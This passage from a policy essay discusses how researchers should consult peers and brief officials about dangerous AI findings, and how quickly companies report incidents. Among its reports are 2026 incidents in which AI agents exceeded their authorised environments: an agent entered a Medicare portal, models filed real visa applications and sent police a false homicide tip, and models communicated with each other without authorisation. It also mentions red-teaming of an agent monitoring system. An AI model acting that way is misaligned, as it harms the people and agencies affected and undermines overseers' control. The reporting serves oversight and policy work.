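6. Who could reduce the danger even if nobody else knew?
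7. How likely is it that briefing the minister now would do more good than waiting, and what would change your answer?

The fourth question can make some of the others less important. *we summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends judging how rare the information would be if you did not share it. If others would soon spread it anyway, controlling what people do with the information makes more sense than hiding it.

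Someone with no stake in the decision collects the answers, removes the names, and sends them round before an hour's discussion. Ten working days should be enough for people who only have to read a page, or two days if attackers may already be using the technique. The team should set the deadline at the start and decide with whatever answers it has by then, because otherwise a slow peer has a veto. (A legal duty to report sooner overrides the deadline.)

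Repeating the tests would take longer. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out in October and November. Work that takes this long will often have to follow the first briefing, and the team can tell officials when to expect it.

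Suppose the engineer replies that one manufacturer makes four of the six flawed programs, and that water companies install repairs only during planned shutdowns. The former official expects the minister to announce a ban within days. The team could revise the page, narrow the audience, delay, or proceed as planned. In this case it would make sense to tell the manufacturer and the agency that defends infrastructure now, and to brief the minister once the first repairs are ready. Because a delay may otherwise never end, a team that delays should name the event it is waiting for and set a date to decide again.

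Finally, the team records who made the decision, what the peers advised, and why it rejected any of their advice. Although Orpheus had asked for advice before going to Washington, rumours still spread that the trip was rather unilateral. Orpheus and hath say that Orpheus would now write down the reasons, the people consulted and the known risks, and circulate the document. The founder of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, did this often. A record also helps the team notice when an assumption has failed and go back to the officials.

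### How to recognise a consultation held for show

A team can follow all these steps after it has made up its mind. It may have booked the meeting with the minister before asking anyone, or sent peers the draft the night before. It may have asked only friends and co-authors, or invited comments on the wording but not on whether to brief. English courts look for similar faults when public bodies consult citizens. A public body must ask while its plans are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons and time for an informed answer, and consider the answers conscientiously.

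It is a good sign if a team can name something it changed after consulting peers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* drew on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and universities, and its final recommendations differed substantially from the initial findings. The researchers also warned readers that taking part did not imply endorsement. A team that tells a minister whom it consulted should give the same warning, since the minister may otherwise assume that all the peers agree with it.

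A consultation can be genuine even if it changes nothing, because the peers may agree. Epoch's three long discussions changed little, but under its rules any of them could have stopped a publication.

The *International AI Safety Report* goes through a much larger review. A panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies comments on drafts, as do reviewers from companies and civil society, but the independent experts who write the report have the final say. People with government experience can point out passages that officials would misread. This process works for a synthesis of published research, but it would be far too slow and involve far too many people for a new flaw in water pumps.

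### Whom to tell first

Under staged disclosure, a team releases a finding to gradually wider audiences and decides at each step whether to go further. The first audience should usually be the smallest group that can reduce the danger. Telling a government institute counts as briefing officials, so even a team that plans to start there should consult its peers first.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a permanent system for this in the United States. Whoever finds a dangerous ability in a model reports it to a coordinator, ideally in government, who sorts the reports and passes serious ones to "defenders", including agencies that protect infrastructure, AI companies, and firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears. The delay helps only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or can't get a model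 that has it. Anyone can download the model in the water-pump example, so secrecy helps only until an attacker thinks of trying it.

The proposal estimates that the coordinator would initially cost about $8 million a year, for 100 to 1,000 reports, and considers several agencies that could host it. The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, had expertise in AI and was not a regulator, so companies might be less afraid to report to it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already shared warnings with private companies. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a shorter memo for policymakers, recommended the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had received companies' reports under President Biden's now-defunct executive order.

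Without such a coordinator, a team has to choose for itself.

| First recipient | What it can do | Main danger | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected company | Repair the flaw or restrict the model | It may stall or play down the problem | A specific flaw with a known owner |
| A technical institute, such as UK AISI or CAISI | Repeat the test and explain it to other officials | It usually can't order anyone to act | An uncertain measurement of a new ability |
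| The agency that defends the systems at risk | Warn operators and help with repairs | Its staff may know little about AI | A threat that is already close |
| Legislators | Change the law or fund an agency | They act slowly and can't easily keep secrets | A gap in the law that public evidence reveals |

Security researchers often tell the affected company first, so that it can fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. This is harder with AI because, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out, some flaws transfer from one model to another. A researcher who warns only one company leaves the others exposed, but warning more companies raises the risk of a leak. Many products also contain AI models without the public knowing, so it is hard to list everyone who needs a warning. Stanford CRFM therefore proposes a central office to pass reports to the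 right people. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes an early pilot in which AI companies would tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them.

Microsoft researchers used staged disclosure for a study that appeared in *Science* in October 2025. They had found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders often missed the genes for them. They first told makers of the software, who could act without a new law, and worked privately with them on a repair before publishing. The improved software still missed some of the redesigned proteins. The published paper described the problem but left out the most sensitive data and code, which the researchers gave to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that reviews each request for access.

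The Microsoft team had to arrange much of this for itself. According to War on the Rocks, which covers defence policy, government and industry have no established channels for sharing information about biological risks, though the channels for cyberattacks are more developed. A team that studies AI and viruses should therefore find out, before it has anything to report, whom it would call.

A technical institute is a good first choice when the team doubts its own measurement. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. Its staff are more likely than a minister to notice a faulty test. Apollo Research wants developers to share early signs of dangerous abilities as soon as they identify them, before releasing a model. That seems to conflict with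 checking first, but an institute can do some of the checking if the team clearly labels the result as unconfirmed. However, the institute belongs to a government, and a worried minister can ask its staff what they know.

Going straight to legislators makes more sense when the message is already public. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing British parliamentarians for the advocacy group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. She mainly wanted more of them to know about the general risks, so secrecy would have defeated the purpose. A new finding has to be more specific than a general warning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* cites Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, who said that he could not write a law based only on fear of advanced models and would have to know which danger it should prevent.

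A poor briefing also does more harm in some places than in others. A parliament has hundreds of members, so a team that fails with one can try another. In the executive branch of a country such as France, only three or four people may matter for a decision on AI, and they may all know one another. Nobody outside the room can correct a mistake made in a private briefing, so peers should examine a private memo at least as carefully as a public article.

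Telling one group first leaves others out. If only large water companies hear about the flaws, small ones stay exposed for longer. Aspen Digital wants public rules for early access to models with strong hacking abilities, starting with who is eligible, so that access does not depend on ad hoc or preferential deals. A team with a single finding can't set up such a scheme, but it can ask the manufacturer to send the fix to all its customers at once.

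### Leaks and conflicts of interest

Each peer you consult could also leak the finding. If each one has a 2% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is about 6% with three peers and 15% with eight. Organisations that hold many secrets also attract thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models. In May, METR noticed attackers systematically probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). METR considered these incidents near misses and spent more on security.

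A team can limit the damage by telling each peer only what she needs to know. In an example from Apollo's 2023 policy, its own engineers would see "model 1" instead of the name of the company whose model they were testing. Similarly, a team can ask a former official how a minister would react without naming the manufacturer whose pumps are vulnerable. A confidentiality agreement can discourage a peer from passing on a draft, but it can't keep what she read from influencing her next project.

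Peers who work at the company concerned know the system best and can spot errors that outsiders would miss, but they may also want to delay bad news. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, shares its reports with developers before publication but keeps control of the analysis and the text.

METR made a similar arrangement in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they at least know whether to worry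 about what is missing. A team preparing a briefing could follow the same principle by letting the company's staff correct facts and point out trade secrets, but not decide whether officials are told.

Experts at rival companies would have less reason to protect the company concerned, though they might gain from its embarrassment. They may also refuse to take part. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* reports that companies hesitate to share test results with one another because they fear losing intellectual property and are unsure whether antitrust law allows such sharing.

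Independent groups can have a stake in the outcome too. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and it refuses work if the pay depends on the result. But in January 2026 it announced that it had taken on investors and was building tools to monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserved places on its board for independent directors who are allowed to put its mission ahead of other considerations. Its plans for its Washington office included advice on what AI risks mean for government procurement. Apollo may be right that governments need better monitoring, but a rule requiring such monitoring could bring it customers. Officials who hear Apollo's advice should know this, and so should anyone who consults it as a peer.

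Consulting peers may be illegal. If an AI model works out classified information about nuclear weapons, a researcher who receives or mishandles it could face criminal penalties in the United States, though the use of AI raises new legal questions. Showing the output to colleagues could increase her legal risk and put them at risk too. She should stop testing and get legal advice, including on how to report the result to the responsible agency. She can still ask peers how officials usually handle such reports, as long as she doesn't reveal what the model produced.

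## The cost of telling officials late or not at all

While a team checks whether an AI model can find flaws in water pumps, the minister responsible may sign a ten-year contract to connect every pump to the internet. If she hasn't heard of the study, she won't wait for it. A briefing delayed by a few weeks may be more careful than a hasty one, but it may also come after the decision, or never.

### Officials who decide without the finding

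When researchers tell officials nothing, officials still hear from companies that sell AI. In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) described American lawmakers as grappling with heavy lobbying on AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies discussed those models with Andrew Garbarino's committee the same month. By August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described executives as "flooding Washington with competing blueprints" for superintelligence and disagreeing over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Companies know their own models best, so such meetings can be useful. But if independent researchers spend the summer on a replication and say nothing, legislators may hear only the companies' accounts.

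Governments have few experts of their own to correct those accounts. CAISI, the American testing centre, had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had been informally asked to report to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its British counterpart had about eight times as much money.

ControlAI found a similar shortage when it briefed more than 70 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures. It estimated that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots occasionally. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Several members and aides said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. One member believed that if a company's AI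 became unacceptably dangerous, the board would stop it.

About one in three of the lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group beforehand that no lawmaker would support wording that strong. Researchers who avoid officials because they expect ridicule are therefore probably too pessimistic, at least about Britain.

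The support doesn't show that the lawmakers understood the risk or that the campaign's policy is right. ControlAI reported its own results, met only people who agreed to a meeting, and had no comparison group. Its staff found that it helped to hand lawmakers a 2023 statement on extinction risk and let them read the names of the prominent scientists and executives who had signed it. Famous names could help a mistaken campaign almost as much as a correct one. Supporting a campaign also commits a lawmaker to much less than voting for a law. And a general warning that is already public is easier to pass on accurately than a new measurement with a wide margin of error.

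### What elected officials are entitled to know

Even a researcher who could predict officials' mistakes would not obviously have the right to prevent them by keeping quiet. Voters can remove a minister who responds badly to a warning, but they can't remove a laboratory director who kept it from her. They also can't judge how she handled a danger nobody told her about. The minister may also know things the researcher doesn't, such as what her intelligence agencies have learned and which defences are already in place. If the researcher withholds a finding because he expects her to ban a model, he is making a policy decision for her, and his skill at testing models gives him no special authority to make it.

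Officials who often misread findings could get better advice instead of fewer findings. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that neither industry nor government should have full control. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she calls for a technically capable agency that can engage deeply with companies on what they build and how they test it. Such an agency would make misreadings less likely and give researchers fewer reasons to hold findings back. The United States does not yet have such an agency, so a team with a finding has to deal with existing officials.

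Defenders of caution can reply that checking a claim is different from concealing it. A team that repeats a test before calling the minister wants to tell her something true, but if it stays silent after confirming the result, it wants to control what she does. Ministers don't expect to see every raw result, and their own staff leave most things out of memos, but the staff answer to the minister and she can ask what they left out. A researcher can accept some of the same accountability by setting a deadline for the check, answering truthfully if the minister asks before then, and telling her afterwards how long he waited and why. If he would be embarrassed to tell her the reason, he is probably concealing the finding.

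Peer consultation is hard to place on either side of this line because it includes asking how officials are likely to respond. If peers predict that the minister will overreact, researchers have good reason to explain the drawbacks of a ban, or to tell an agency that can make repairs first, but much less reason to keep a confirmed finding from her permanently. Exceptions include working attack code, which few ministers need to see, and surveillance methods that a government would use against its own citizens.

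The democratic objection also applies when one part of a government withholds information from another. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. A researcher who tells only CAISI about a result can't assume that any elected legislator will learn of it.

### How much evidence is enough

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may leave society vulnerable. Researchers face a similar dilemma when deciding when to brief officials.

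In 2024, the dispute arose over an actual AI safety bill, California's SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

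Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answer all three in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating can make it harder to obtain, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so a legislator who later asked for evidence about such failures would have found little.

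Other evidence doesn't exist until a disaster happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Casper and his co-authors add that technology companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI. This is a problem for peer consultation, because the peers a team consults may have funders who would prefer that the evidence never be judged strong enough.

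Industries have used the same demand for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also criticises the article by Bommasani and his co-authors for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had for-profit affiliations. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but doesn't say which.

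Bommasani and his co-authors set a high standard for policies that commit a government heavily, while Casper and his co-authors mainly defend rules that would produce evidence. A government could satisfy both by encouraging tests before release, protecting outside testers from lawsuits, and making companies disclose how they manage risks. It could also decide in advance how it would respond to particular evidence. If a ministry had already stated that two independent confirmations of a hacking ability would trigger extra testing but not a ban, a team that found such an ability would have much less reason to fear reporting it.

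A researcher who waits for a check before telling officials should choose one with a definite end, such as "a second laboratory will repeat the test on ten other programs by 1 March", rather than wait "until the science is settled". Even a good check can take too long to wait for. The trial of AI assistance in biology, for example, took place two years after the first warnings.

### When a check is worth the delay

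A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a finding is 70% likely to be right. If it is right, telling officials leads to a good policy worth 8, in whatever units the team uses to compare benefits and harms. If it is wrong, telling them leads to a mistaken policy that costs 10. Permanent silence is worth nothing. The expected value of telling officials now is:

0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.6

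A two-month check would catch most errors and reduce the chance that officials act on a mistake from 30% to 5%. If delay were free, checking first would be worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.05 × 10, or 5.1. But when the finding is right, each month without the good policy has a cost, c. The expected cost of two months is 0.7 × 2c, so the value of checking first is:

5.1 − 1.4c

This is more than 2.6 only if c is below about 1.8, so the team should check first unless the good policy would lose more than about 22% of its original value each month.

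The answer depends heavily on how confident the team is at the start. The table keeps the other assumptions the same, including a check that catches five out of six errors.

| Chance that the finding is right | Value of telling now | Value of checking first, if delay were free | Check first if a month's delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
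| 95% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.2 |

A team that is 95% sure should rarely wait two months. But if the true chance that it is right is only 70%, it will skip checks it should have made.

The monthly cost of delay, c, should include what other people might do in the meantime. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that a lobbyist persuades officials to adopt a policy that the finding would have prevented, at a cost of 5. That adds 1 to c, so a delay that would otherwise have cost 1 a month costs 2. At 70% confidence, this is above the threshold of 1.8 and reverses the decision to wait. People who think researchers are too cautious are often arguing, in effect, that researchers underestimate c. If the check also rejects one correct finding in ten, the threshold at 70% confidence falls to about 1.5.

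The team could also tell officials at once that the result is unconfirmed and ask only for cheap, temporary measures, such as having water companies watch for attacks. Suppose these measures halve the harm from delay if the finding is right and waste 0.5 if it is wrong. If c is 1, this option is worth 4.25, compared with 3.7 for checking the result before telling officials and 2.6 for asking for the full policy at once.

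This works only if officials stick to the temporary measures. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that the minister will adopt the full policy immediately, it is better to check without telling officials. All these numbers are invented, and no team could estimate them precisely. They are still useful for finding where people disagree, because two people who argue about "caution" may agree about everything except how much a month's delay matters.

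### Why incidents shouldn't wait

The calculation applies to research findings, which are claims about what AI systems can do or are likely to do. An incident is something that a system has already done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. (American government sites were also among the targets of break-ins by OpenAI models, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.)

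An agency doesn't need a tested theory about AI to fix a security flaw in its website. It also has logs that the company lacks, so telling it early can improve the investigation. A mistaken notice wastes a day of a few technicians' time, which is much less serious than passing a bad law. An organisation whose system an agent has entered also has a stronger claim to be told than a minister has to be told about an experiment.

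An incident may also support a broader finding, which does need checking. Anthropic reviewed several earlier cyber incidents and concluded that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The company agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate independently. Eight weeks is reasonable for explaining why a model misbehaved, but far too long to wait before telling the owner of an affected website about the incident.

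Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a report can be late because the company took a long time to notice the incident, or because it noticed promptly but took a long time to tell anyone.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told the affected authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |
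| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | 18 July | Late September | The week of 5 October |

Anthropic failed to notice the false tip for nine or ten weeks, then took less than three weeks to report it. Only better monitoring could have shortened the longer part of that delay, because a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have applied yet. OpenAI waited at least ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, after it learned about the Medicare portal.

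Staff may also see something without realising it matters. Casar (2026), one of the two legislators behind the bills to pause advanced AI development, notes in a letter to Amodei that an OpenAI team observed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but that nobody escalated it.

His letter also contains a good argument for disclosing quickly. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, the earliest of which had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If OpenAI had waited until it could fully explain what had gone wrong, Anthropic would probably have found its own incidents later.

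### Whether Anthropic told the government too late

The visa applications began as an exercise in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, and according to Hoefer, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the 20 applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

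American officials complained less about the applications than about when they were told of them. Amodei did not mention any incidents on government websites when he attended a meeting with President Trump in late September. Anthropic told officials on Thursday 8 October and published an account the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

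Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. The White House dated the discovery to late September, in a statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Amodei could have hidden the incidents at the meeting only if his staff had already found them and told him, and neither account establishes whether they had.

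The reply reasonably defends the date of the full report. Anthropic had to find out which sites its models had reached, and an inaccurate list would have sent agencies looking for problems they didn't have. But the reply doesn't explain why the company couldn't send the State Department two sentences as soon as it confirmed that a model had used the live form. The case for telling the police early was even stronger, since only they could tell whether a detective had spent time on the false tip. The damage was mainly to officials' trust. Anthropic did report the incidents itself, and it judged their real-world impact to be minimal.

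Casar had asked some of the right questions a month earlier. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. In his letter of 2 September, he complained that the company had not said whether it could now confirm that these were the only incidents, or whether it had told any government body about other times a model acted outside its authorised environment. By then the models had filed all 20 visa applications. If the White House is right about when the applications were discovered, Anthropic couldn't have told him about them, but it could have said plainly what its search did not cover. Silence is much harder to defend as part of a check when an elected official has asked directly.

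Slow answers can also provoke the overreaction that researchers fear. In spring 2026, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access but, according to White House officials, took days to identify them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* reports that senior officials began to consider export controls during the wait. In June, Amazon told them about a security vulnerability in a new Anthropic model. They saw it as the latest in a series of lapses and sought the order that made Anthropic withdraw the model.

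A person close to Anthropic disputed this account, saying the company had not withheld the recipient's name and that officials first threatened export controls after Amazon's report. If the officials are right, a few days' delay over a list of customers helped turn a software flaw into a shutdown. It also mattered that Amazon, not Anthropic, told them about the flaw.

### Deadlines, liability and whistleblowers

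Several governments have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, so companies can't always decide for themselves how long to wait.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
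| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

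Under the EU code, these deadlines apply to a first report, and the company can supply the details later. Such a report is close to the two-sentence notice Anthropic could have sent. But many of the incidents of 2026 would not clearly have triggered any of these duties. Twenty unprocessed visa applications, for example, would clearly not meet California's definition, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk.

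The White House tried to fill the gap after Anthropic's disclosure. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must disclose incidents and repair the harm, but it named no penalties or means of enforcement, as Aydogan notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Eight days later Jay Clayton, the task force's head, was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance. It covers significant actions that a model takes without instructions and that break its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company. It also covers near misses, which Hoefer considers valuable because they can reveal failures that keep almost happening.

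Companies have a legal reason to say little, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report of what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. In mid-November the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report more of them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. This could bring in reports that threats would not, but companies that face less liability also have less reason to prevent incidents. Agencies could keep some pressure on companies by protecting only those that report promptly. It is too early to know whether the proposal has produced more reports.

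Whistleblower laws are useful when a company's review never ends. SB 53 protects AI developers' staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and lets them go straight to the authorities.

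These laws protect only people who report serious dangers or breaches of the law. Suppose a tester in California has one alarming measurement, and her manager wants two more months to repeat it. If she calls the minister herself and can't point to a specific and substantial danger, SB 53 may not protect her, so she should talk to a lawyer first. She can also ask her manager to put in writing when the check will end.
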